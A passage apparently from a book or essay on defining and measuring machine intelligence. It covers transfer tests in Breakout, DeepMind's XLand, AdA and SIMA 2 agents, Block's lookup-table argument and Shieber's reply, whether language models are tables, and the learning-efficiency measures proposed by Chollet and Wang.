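| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A3C's scores varied widely from one game to the next, and Kansky and colleagues give no score for it on the standard version, so the table alone does not show how far its performance fell. They also trained it for only 200,000 frames, very few by Atari standards. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports that A3C scored over 400 points on ordinary Breakout and at most 3 on altered versions. Training the same network further on the altered games did not restore its performance, and in some cases the earlier training made the results worse.

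Kansky and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned which bricks earned points. During training, hitting a brick of any of six colours earned a point, hitting one of two other colours lost a point, and the colours were mixed together. For the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.77 points. A3C showed no preference, averaging −3.80 with the picture alone and 1.55 with labels.

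The Schema Network's success shows that experience of one version of Breakout contained enough information to play the others. But the system relied on people to supply the objects, and the team tested it only in simple games with no randomness. Although it transferred knowledge between versions of Breakout better than A3C did, those versions are a small family of tasks.

### The learning program and the trained agent

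The program that learned dozens of Atari games was a training procedure, and the agent that failed when a paddle moved was one network produced by such a procedure. These results look contradictory if we call both "the Atari agent," but a broad procedure can produce a narrow network.

Suppose a learning program L produces the agent L(μ) after training in game μ, and V measures how well an agent does in a game, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over n games, the average for the learning program is

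(1/n) × Σ V(L(μᵢ), μᵢ),

because a different agent plays each game. The average for the agent trained on game j is

(1/n) × Σ V(L(μⱼ), μᵢ),

because the same agent plays them all. If there are 49 games, and each agent scores 0.9 in its own game and nothing elsewhere, the learning program averages 0.9 and every trained agent averages about 0.018. A headline that gives the first number and a critic who gives the second are both right.

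In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the scale proposed by Legg and Hutter, who also co-wrote the paper. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so they argue that we should compare it with a network's design and training algorithm together, not with an already trained network. Both should be judged by the rewards they collect over a whole lifetime. To compare AIXI with a trained model, we must first give AIXI the same training data, because the model has already learned from it.

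The lifetime standard is harsher than the one DeepMind used in 2015. It would count every ball the Atari agent missed in its 38 days of practice, whereas DeepMind measured only the trained agent's performance. Under the lifetime standard, it would also matter that people started a new training run for each game. When a network trains on one task after another, the later training often destroys the earlier skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy, the Progressive Network, freezes the old network and adds a new one beside it for each task. Kansky and colleagues point out that the number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of tasks. In their experiment, a Progressive Network trained on ordinary Breakout still needed considerable practice to cope with the wall in the middle.

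A learning program that works on 57 games is an achievement in generality, but the Breakout player it produces has none of that generality. To get a broad agent rather than a broad training procedure, researchers had to train one network on many tasks and then test it on others.

### XLand: one agent and thousands of unseen tasks

DeepMind tried this on a very large scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), which describes XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. Each world has ramps, floors at different heights, and spheres, cubes, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each game gives every player a goal made from simple relations, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". Worlds of nine by nine tiles alone have more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts,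 and the team calculated that there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

The agent saw the world in first person, as in a video game, and was given its goal. It was not shown its reward, so it had to tell from the picture whether it had succeeded. Most random tasks would have been too hard or too easy to learn from, so the training program kept selecting tasks suited to the agent's current ability. In one experiment, removing this selection cut the score by about 65 per cent.

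To favour breadth, Stooke and colleagues ordered each agent's scores across the test games from worst to median. They called one agent better than another only if it scored at least as high at every point in this order and higher at one or more. An agent that excelled at fewer than half of the games and scored nothing on the rest would rank below a more broadly competent one. In Legg and Hutter's sum, by contrast, a specialist can come first if its one environment carries enough weight.

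The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven sets of opponents or partners. The final agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of them. The team examined the rest and concluded that they were impossible even for a human, mostly because they required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent pick something up or stand in a certain place.

This standard is easy to meet, since a task lasted 900 steps and the agent needed a reward on only one. The team also decided which tasks were impossible after seeing where the agent failed. The agent's scores relative to a reference are more informative. It reached at least 82 per cent of the reference score in nine-tenths of the test games, and its median was 112 per cent. The reference came from the best mixture of DeepMind's own agents, so a median of 112 per cent does not mean the agent played better than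 a human.

The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a high floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that could never occur in the generated worlds. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have been searching for a way up, or may just have been moving objects around because it had nothing better to try. The agent failed when a task required several such ramps.

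It also failed when it had to build a bridge over a chasm to reach its target. It walked into the chasm instead and could not get out. None of its training worlds had contained a place with no escape, so it could not have learned from experience that a mistake might be permanent. Hutter's example of the doors to heaven and hell poses the same difficulty.

In a third failure, the agent had to lead another player to a particular floor. The player always followed the agent, but the agent never tested whether it would. After about 30 minutes of further training, the agent learned to lead the player there in an easier version of the task. Its earlier broad training had given it a head start even on tasks it could not yet do. Across a selection of the hand-written tasks, further training of this kind raised its average score from 39 to 77 per cent of a generous upper limit, while a new network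 with the same amount of training reached 9 per cent.

### Learning in memory, with the parameters frozen

The XLand agent changed its parameters to learn a new task. DeepMind's next agent, AdA, could adapt to one without changing its parameters. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes a new version of XLand in which objects could react with each other. For instance, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube take their place. The system could hide these rules from the agent. The team put the number of possible tasks at over 10⁴⁰.

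The agent had several attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. After each attempt the world returned to its starting state, but the agent kept its memory. Suppose it needs a purple cube and there isn't one. On the first attempt, it might carry a sphere to a pyramid and see both vanish without producing anything useful. On the second, it can avoid that pair and try the sphere with a cube. Once this produces the purple cube, it can use the remaining attempts to find a quicker route.

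We can write the agent's choice of action as

aₜ ~ π_θ(hₜ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and hₜ for the record of what the agent has seen, done and received so far. During training, the program adjusts θ so that the agent does well over a whole series of attempts. An agent that ignored its earlier attempts would repeat its mistakes and score badly, so training favours parameters that make good use of the record. During the test, θ stays fixed and only hₜ changes. The same network then acts differently on the fifth attempt because it has a different record to work from.

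The Adaptive Agents Team found that an ordinary recurrent network, whose memory is a single running summary of its whole past, could not adapt in these worlds. A transformer, which can refer back to particular earlier moments, did best. The team reported that AdA adapted to unseen tasks about as quickly as human players who had trained in the same kind of world.

AdA still counts as a learning agent, because it discovered facts about a task that its parameters didn't contain, such as which two objects make a purple cube, and then used them. AIXI also learns this way, since its formula never changes and only its history grows. It would be odd for a definition of learning to exclude AIXI, since it is the ideal learner.

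Still, learning in memory differs in important ways from learning by changing parameters. Changes to parameters last, but the system wiped AdA's memory between tasks, so AdA lost everything it had found out. Memory also has limited room, and the agent can use it only in ways that training has made possible. AdA learned to work out hidden reactions between objects because its training was full of them, and nothing in its results suggests that it could learn a language in the same way.

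AdA also complicates the distinction between a learning program and a trained agent, because the trained agent was itself a learning program, though a narrower one than the procedure that produced it. DeepMind's training procedure might work in many kinds of environments, while the agent it produced could learn quickly within XLand.

### How new is a world from the same generator?

An agent could not have memorised every task in a set of 10⁴⁰, so almost any test task will be new to it in one sense. But we can't infer from the size of the set how many different abilities its tasks demand. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to multiply one ten-digit number by another, and a pocket calculator will get the right answer even for a pair it has never been given.

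Much in XLand stays the same from task to task. Players always have the same controls, objects obey the same physics, and the builders use a limited set of tiles. Stooke and colleagues treat the colour of an object as having almost no effect on difficulty, so many of the 10³⁷ games are the same game in different colours. Hide-and-seek was a new combination of familiar parts. It was never part of training, but Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent often had the goal of seeing another player who was busy with something else.

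New combinations of familiar things can be hard to handle. A3C could not cope with a raised paddle, and most of what people do in a new job also combines things they have done before. But tasks from the same generator share regularities that its designers may not notice, and an agent can come to depend on them. XLand's generator always provided a way out, and the agent, which had come to depend on this, walked into the chasm. The maze-running mouse that went to the corner instead of the cheese had relied on a similar regularity. Held-out tasks from the same generator cannot expose this dependence, because they have the same regularities.

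Such a test therefore measures generality over the environments the generator can produce. Widening the generator would raise the same question about the wider one. A more direct check is to use environments that somebody else made for another purpose, or that designers deliberately made unfamiliar, like the games of ARC-AGI-3.

### SIMA 2 in other people's games

Google DeepMind took the first approach with SIMA 2, an agent it announced in November 2025. SIMA 2 follows instructions in ordinary language and plays commercial video games using the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person would. According to the SIMA Team's technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose language model that can also interpret images. The team trained it further on recordings of people playing, and then by trial and error.

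SIMA 2 trained on seven commercial games and three research environments. The team then tested it in two games it had not trained on, using ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. Different companies had made these games, with different menus and mechanics. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 kinds, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. In *The Gunk*, a story game with a suction device unlike anything in its training, SIMA 2 followed a person's instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It worked out how to use the device from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen.

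These worlds are new in a stronger sense than XLand's test tasks, but not entirely new. ASKA involves gathering, crafting, building and fighting, as several of the training games do. The internet has a great deal of text and video about Minecraft, and the SIMA Team chose the game partly to see how far Gemini's existing knowledge of it would help. SIMA 2 had never played Minecraft but may have been trained on a lot of text about it. Such knowledge is useful, and people rely on it too, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from adapting to a new environment. This problem underlies Chollet's complaint that developers can produce skill with training data.

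Knowledge alone was not enough to do well at the tasks. Without the extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0 per cent. But the extra training lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by about 8 per cent on a coding test, 15 per cent on a mathematics test and 20 per cent on a science test. The team calls these losses modest.

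For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they completed about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a human newcomer, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People tended to fail by running out of time, and the agent by exploring badly.

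The comparison also leaves out learning, which is what people are best at. The team counted only first attempts because players picked up the mechanics and layout within two or three tasks and were no longer beginners. That was a reasonable way to compare starting points, but if general intelligence is the ability to learn in new environments, we would want to measure the improvement over those two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has a short memory because it has to respond quickly, so it can carry little from one part of a long game to the next.

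SIMA 2 can improve by changing its parameters. In another experiment in ASKA, one Gemini model set tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and a second Gemini model watched the videos and marked them out of 100. The team then trained SIMA 2 on the marked attempts and repeated the process. The original agent reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. The later versions passed all of them, and their average mark exceeded that of people with several hours' experience of the game. The marking model was from the same family as SIMA 2, although the team had adjusted the marking scheme to agree with human judgements on a small sample.

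The team also let the first Gemini model choose tasks that would help SIMA 2 advance in the game. The resulting agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. No person had demonstrated how to play ASKA, so this is good evidence that the whole system can learn in a new environment. But SIMA 2 is only the player in that system, which also includes a task-setter, a marker and the software that retrains the network. A person new to ASKA does all these jobs while playing, choosing what to practise, noticing whether it worked and remembering the result.

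## Block's machine that answers from a stored table

The agents that played Atari games or explored XLand all learned or calculated their moves. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes an imaginary machine that holds a conversation as sensibly as a person without learning or calculating its replies. He uses it to argue that behaviour alone can't make a system intelligent.

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He argues against a repaired version of the Turing test. The ordinary test depends on human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one. In the 1960s, for example, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so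 that she could talk to it in private.

Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. Under the revised definition, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to keep replying sensibly to whatever anyone says. Because only the capacity is required, paralysed people and clever people who pretend to be stupid still count as intelligent. The system must be able to answer sensibly every question a judge could have asked, not just the ones the judge did ask.

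### Every conversation on tape

A person can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list all the conversations in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The judge answers, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences. This continues until the hour is up. A simpler version stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say.

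This machine has exactly the capacity that the definition requires, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It only matches sentences and copies out the next one. If he is right, the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view Block calls psychologism.

Psychologism allows that a being can be intelligent without thinking as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, though their minds work on quite different principles. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour are too simple to count as intelligent. He can't say exactly what "richness" the table lacks, but he doesn't think he has to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we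 had no better one.

### A table for an agent

Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. Suppose a Martian's eyes sent its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. Nobody would call the Martian unintelligent for that reason. But the number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences that could arrive in a given time. Programmers could in principle store an action for every sequence, and a robot with this table would act as sensibly as a person in every situation.

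We can work out the size of such a table for a small case. Suppose an agent receives one of 10 possible observations at each of 50 steps, with any reward included in the observation. The table needs an action for every history of observations, which makes

10 + 10² + … + 10⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁵⁰

entries. It doesn't have to list the agent's own past actions, because the table already determines them. If the agent has only two actions to choose from, each entry takes one bit. At a density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the table would fill a ball with a radius of about 30 million kilometres, roughly half the distance from the Sun to Mercury. A task in XLand lasted 900 steps, and each observation was a picture.

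### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block himself raised the objection that the table would be too large. He estimated that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

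The size of the table does matter if we want to know what a good performance tells us about an actual machine. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. He took speech to carry about 16.7 bits of information per second, from 200 words a minute at 5 bits a word. Each extra second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000, and a machine that can store N bits lasts for at most

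t = log₂(N) / 16.7

seconds. Shieber generously allowed one bit in every cube a Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) across, which is vastly denser than any real memory. Even so, a machine the size of the universe would run out after 37 seconds. Allowing for the time that signals take to cross the machine reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit per cubic centimetre would last less than six. On the same generous assumptions, a table for an agent with 10 possible observations per step would outgrow the universe at 184 steps.

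So a machine that talks sensibly for several minutes on whatever subject the judge picks is not working from a complete table. In his earlier paper on the Turing test, Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that passing the test is very nearly proof that a machine does something richer than memorising. Block could accept this, since it is a claim about evidence, not about what intelligence is. Shieber claims only that, given some very weak assumptions about physics, Block's argument fails to show that passing is insufficient for intelligence. He doesn't claim to have shown that passing is sufficient, and some other argument might show that it isn't.

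In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) discusses what the richer process might be. If a compact program could pass the test, the natural explanation for how it fits so much sensible behaviour into so little space is that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but is reluctant to endorse it as an account of minds. It would imply that two programs could behave identically, yet one would have a mind because it was small and the other would lack one because it was astronomically large.

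The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed defining a system as intelligent if it responds sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that Dennett thereby concedes his point, because this is a condition on what happens inside the system. Block also thinks the condition is hard to state. If it forbids exponential growth altogether, it may exclude humans, whose minds may cope only because most of their tasks are short. If it only requires the growth to stay manageable for long enough, some version of Block's machine might meet it.

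Dennett's condition is a small concession to Block's point. It limits how large a system may be relative to what it does, but doesn't restrict how the system works. Someone who judges intelligence by performance could accept the condition without changing their verdict on any machine that could be built.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block argues that the table seems stupid because its replies only echo the people who wrote them. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent. Unlike the person at the other end of a radio, who has to hear the question, the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Block also tells the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own by copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book.

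Block thinks that if builders give a machine general ways to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. He therefore rejects the objection that we could credit the programmers with the intelligence of any machine. The table's programmers supplied the answers themselves rather than a method for finding them. When the table produces a pun, one of them had already thought of that pun for that conversation.

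But the programmers cannot be the whole explanation. Block says in a footnote that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, even though it would have no programmers whose intelligence it could echo. His verdict must then rest on the simplicity of what the machine does, which is harder to defend. Most people will agree that Jones is no chess genius, because they can see where his moves came from. If the table came from nowhere, Block has little to persuade anyone who doesn't already feel that looking up answers is too simple to be intelligence.

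### Environments that nobody foresaw

One objection to Block's machine is that its programmers fix the table in advance, so it seems bound to fail in an environment they did not foresee. General intelligence is supposed to be the ability to do well in new environments, so this failure would explain what the machine lacks without referring to its inner workings. Block considers a version of this objection in which the judge asks about the latest news from the Middle East. He replies that a machine that doesn't know the news isn't therefore stupid, and that the programmers could simulate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years.

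There is a better reply, because a complete table lists histories of observations, not environments. Consider again the coin-guessing player who kept a tally of past tosses. There are three possible results per round, so a table for ten guesses needs

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁹ = 29,524

entries, which would fit easily on a phone. We could fill in each entry with the guess that the player with the tally would make after that history. The table would then earn exactly as much as that player with any pair of coins, including coins with a bias we had never thought of. Its later guesses would even depend on what it had observed, as a learning agent's do. We would have done the adapting beforehand, by working out what a good learner would do in every case.

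So requiring success in new environments doesn't rule out a complete table, only one with gaps, because a new environment may produce a history that isn't listed. Even a complete table fails if the environment presents a kind of observation that the table doesn't cover, or runs longer than the table covers. In the eleventh round of the coin game, the table has no entry to use, while the player with the tally continues as before.

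Block answers the last of these by pointing out that people have a limit too. Few could keep up a conversation for 90 years, and nobody could for 500, so we can't require an intelligent being to go on forever. That seems right, but it defends only a table long enough to last a human lifetime. In practice, any table that covers more than a toy problem must have enormous gaps. The universe is too small to hold a complete one, and new environments expose the gaps in an incomplete one. Together these facts exclude every table we might meet, though neither does alone. They don't affect Block's claim, which is about a complete table that is merely conceivable.

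### The view that only performance matters

Legg discusses Block's machine in his thesis and is happy to accept it. He writes that he and Hutter "simply do not care" whether an agent earns a very high score on their universal measure with a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. A table could earn such a score. Suppose there are finitely many possible observations, and a table copies AIXI's action for every history up to some length. Total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the reward remaining after that length shrinks towards zero as the table gets longer. A long enough table would therefore score as close to AIXI as we like, but nobody could compile it because nobody can compute AIXI's actions.

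Legg accepts that his definition may not match everyday intuitions, but he thinks a technical term doesn't have to. People who say they feel full of energy don't mean quite what a physicist means by the word, and this isn't a problem for physics. He also cites the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who accepted that aeroplanes moved through the air at great speed but denied that they were flying, because birds did something different. Everyone else extended the word to cover planes, and Legg expects the same to happen with "intelligence".

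Block and Legg therefore disagree partly because they are discussing different concepts. Block is describing our existing concept of intelligence, and he thinks performance can mislead us about whether something has it, as Jones's chess does. Legg wants a concept that picks out the machines engineers are trying to build. Block's example is a good objection to the claim that Legg's definition captures what we already mean by intelligence, but not to the claim that the ability it defines is important.

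Still, even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to look inside a machine. Testers see how it does in a few environments and have to infer how it would do in others. After ten rounds of the coin game, the table and the player with the tally have identical records, and we can predict the eleventh round only if we know which is which.

People often discuss Block's machine together with the Chinese room from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). In that thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a program's rules so well that the written replies seem to come from a fluent speaker. Searle argues that no program can produce understanding merely by manipulating symbols, however complicated its rules. Legg gives much the same answer to both thought experiments. If understanding affects what an agent can do, the score already reflects it, and if it doesn't,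 it makes no practical difference.

### Are language models tables?

Large language models have revived Block's question of whether a machine that answers from a stored table would be intelligent, because critics sometimes describe them as storing patterns from their training text and repeating them. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) cites Block's machine but asks whether language models are such tables in the first place.

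Language models cannot store a complete table. Block quotes an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, while even the largest models have only trillions of parameters (around 10¹²). A model might still work from a partial table, and researchers can test for this by giving it inputs that were not in its training data.

Yetman describes an experiment with a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, the network still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time when tested on ordinary games. A table of memorised games could not have done this. But the network only had to produce legal moves, not good ones, and it played only Othello.

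Another experiment gave a general language model 60 examples that paired colour names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. The examples all came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the experimenters paired codes and names at random. They then shifted all the pairings together, so that each code had the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent, though it could hardly have memorised these pairings.

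A defender of the table view could say that language models look for the nearest match instead of an exact one. A translation program that stores French words for "cat" and "kitten" might compare pairs of letters, find that "kitty" is closest to "kitten", and answer *chaton*. Yetman replies that sorting inputs by their features involves representing those features, so nearest-match lookup is not an alternative to the view that models process representations. The reply supports Yetman's conclusion, which is deliberately neutral about whether models think or understand, but it would not satisfy Block, because matching pairs of letters is hardly richer than looking up whole words.

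Besides the complete table, Block suggested a machine that would combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program. He thought it might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. Language models may similarly rely on stored text for some answers and on more general methods for others. Yetman claims only that representations drive the models' behaviour in some cases, so we would have to investigate each kind of task separately to find out which method a model is using.

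## Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system learns

Block's machine converses well because its programmers have already written every reply. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, made a similar complaint about real AI systems. He argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task or by training the system on unlimited examples of it. Either way, a high score is little evidence of how the system would cope with anything else. Chollet proposed measuring how much skill a system gains relative to the knowledge and experience it uses.

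### Two ways to buy skill

In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer had worked out how to solve them and written down the method. Chollet thinks the only intelligence involved in such cases is the developer's, and that the program is no more intelligent than the paper someone writes a proof on.

Training data can have the same effect. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with good actions for each, and in a new situation copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough examples this program could master any video game, even though more data does not improve its method. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were much like this. OpenAI Five, for instance, beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than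 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. DeepMind's AdA is harder to describe in this way, because in 2023 it worked out hidden reactions between objects within a few attempts.

We have good reason to be impressed by a strong human chess player, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for other things. We can't infer such abilities in a machine that plays well, because its makers may have found a shortcut that works only for chess. Chollet therefore attributes intelligence to whatever acquires the skill. For the Atari agents, that is the program that trains the networks. He treats a finished network as a product of intelligence and calls it a "skill program".

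### New to the system and new to its developers

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and Chollet distinguishes two kinds by whose earlier situations count. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system itself has not met. A classifier shows it by recognising a cat in a new photograph, even if an engineer who has studied thousands of cat pictures wrote rules that cover that photograph. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met, which amounts to treating the developers as part of the system. Humans have this ability too. Evolution is the nearest thing we have to a developer, and we can learn linear algebra although nothing in our evolutionary past involved it.

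Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalise. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation means coping with new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new pictures. Broad generalisation covers a category of related tasks, including situations the makers could not foresee. A household robot would need it to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and the only examples Chollet knew of in 2019 were living things. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation over the tasks of human life.

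By this standard, tests on unseen levels of a familiar game measure only local generalisation. Developers who have the level generator can also produce as much training data as they want. Chollet would prefer an independent examiner to invent related games unknown to the developers and measure how much experience the system needs to reach a set standard in each. For example, an agent trained on Dota 2 might have to learn a rival game such as League of Legends. The altered versions of Breakout were a test of roughly this kind, except that the same team designed both the games and one of the systems tested.

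### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Like Legg and Hutter, he uses Kolmogorov complexity, but he applies it to solutions instead of environments. Let Sol be the shortest program that performs a task to a required standard, and let H(Sol) be its length in bits. H(Sol | X) is the number of further bits needed to produce Sol when X is already available.

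A system's priors are the share of the solution that it starts with,

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol),

where S₀ is the system before it begins to learn the task. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts. The system's experience is the relevant new information it receives, added up over every step of training,

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, dₜ)] / H(Sol),

where Sₜ is the system at step t and dₜ is the data it receives at that step. If the system fails to absorb a piece of information, the same information is still new to it next time and counts again. P can therefore never exceed 1, but E can, because a slow learner may have to receive the same information many times.

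Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when we have both the initial system and B, the shortest program that does perfectly in training:

GD = H(Sol | B, S₀) / H(Sol).

Suppose a system is learning to label points on a line and has seen that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both points. If −0.1 is also true, this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. GD is zero if the simplest rule that fits the training data also works in the test, so Chollet gives no credit for such tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, favours agents that guess the simplest pattern.

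The complete formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)],

where θ is the required level of skill, ω is the value we place on reaching it, and p(C) is the probability of a particular course of training C. The sum includes only courses of training that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system loses credit if it succeeds only some of the time. In a second version, each system counts at the highest skill it can reach.

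### Fifty actions and five million

Suppose two agents learn a new game. One plays perfectly after 50 actions and the other after 5 million, and from then on each earns one point per action. A third agent plays perfectly from the start because its developers knew the game and built in the solution.

Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and both learners start with 200 of those bits, so P = 0.2. Suppose also that GD is 0.5 for both learners and that θ and ω are 1. The fast learner receives 6 relevant bits per action, or 300 in all, so E = 0.3 and its score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The slow learner receives only one relevant bit it hasn't yet absorbed every 100 actions. That is 50,000 bits over 5 million actions, so E = 50 and its score is 0.5 / 50.2, or about 0.01. The third agent already has the whole solution, so its GD is zero and therefore its score is too.

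| Agent | Final reward per action | Total reward over 10 million actions | Chollet's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns in 50 actions | 1 | 9,999,950 | 1 |
| Learns in 5 million actions | 1 | 5,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Starts with the solution | 1 | 10,000,000 | 0 |

Final reward does not distinguish the three agents. Lifetime reward, the basis of Legg and Hutter's measure, is higher for the fast learner than for the slow one, but the size of the gap depends on the length of the lifetime. The slow learner has earned nothing after 1,000 actions, but trails by only 0.05 per cent after 10 billion. The third agent ranks first on lifetime reward, which does not depend on where an agent's knowledge came from, but last on Chollet's formula. Block's machine would also score zero on that formula, even if a cosmic accident had produced it, because the formula counts whatever a system starts with.

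The slow learner took 100,000 times as many actions as the fast one, but the fast one scores only 100 times higher, because most of the slow learner's actions gave it no new information. If the slow learner had spent nearly all its 5 million actions walking into a wall it already understood, then learned the game in the last 50, the two would score the same. Chollet wants to avoid penalising systems for noisy data, but an agent that chooses its own actions is partly responsible for the data it gets.

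ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, avoids this problem in its newer, interactive games by counting actions. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winning agent in a trial competition took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. The foundation's charts of human play end at 600 actions per game, though some people needed more.

### Fast learners that stay weak

An efficient learner need not become very good at anything. In the version of the formula that counts each system at its best, an agent that quickly reaches a skill of 0.2 and never improves can outscore one that slowly reaches 1. If their efficiencies are those of the two learners above, they score 0.2 and 0.01 respectively. This ranking seems wrong if we want to know which agent could discover a drug. We could reverse it by placing a much higher value ω on high skill, but the reversal would then come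 from our judgement about value.

Chollet argues that we can't meaningfully compare the efficiency of systems that end up at very different levels of skill. He proposes choosing a threshold that both can reach and measuring how much experience each needs to get there. This is a sensible way to compare learners, but it leaves out anything that only one of them can do, which is much of why people are interested in superintelligence. Chollet does think that machines could surpass human intelligence, by which he means that they might generalise better than humans do, or over a wider range of tasks.

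### Wang's definition: adaptation that may fail

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, also considers learning more important to intelligence than skill. He defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, so an intelligent system has to act before it knows all it needs to, with limited time and memory. The system does not have to succeed to count as intelligent, but AIXI would not qualify because it has unlimited computing power.

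In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang suggests plotting a system's ability to solve problems against time. A system with fixed abilities, which he calls "instinctive", produces a horizontal line, however great those abilities are. A learning system produces a rising line, and the slope indicates its intelligence. IQ was originally a similar measure, since a ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 had the abilities of a normal twelve-year-old. This worked because babies start with very similar abilities. With a computer, we can't tell from a single test whether it learned an ability or had it built in.

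Wang stresses that an intelligent system tries to adapt but may not succeed, because it has to rely on past experience and the future may be different. Suppose the rules of a game change every 40 actions and an agent needs 50 to master them. Chollet's formula gives this agent a score of zero, because no training can bring it to the required skill level. Wang could still call it intelligent if it keeps adjusting to what it has observed. He also accepts that an instinctive system will do better in an environment that never changes, or changes predictably.

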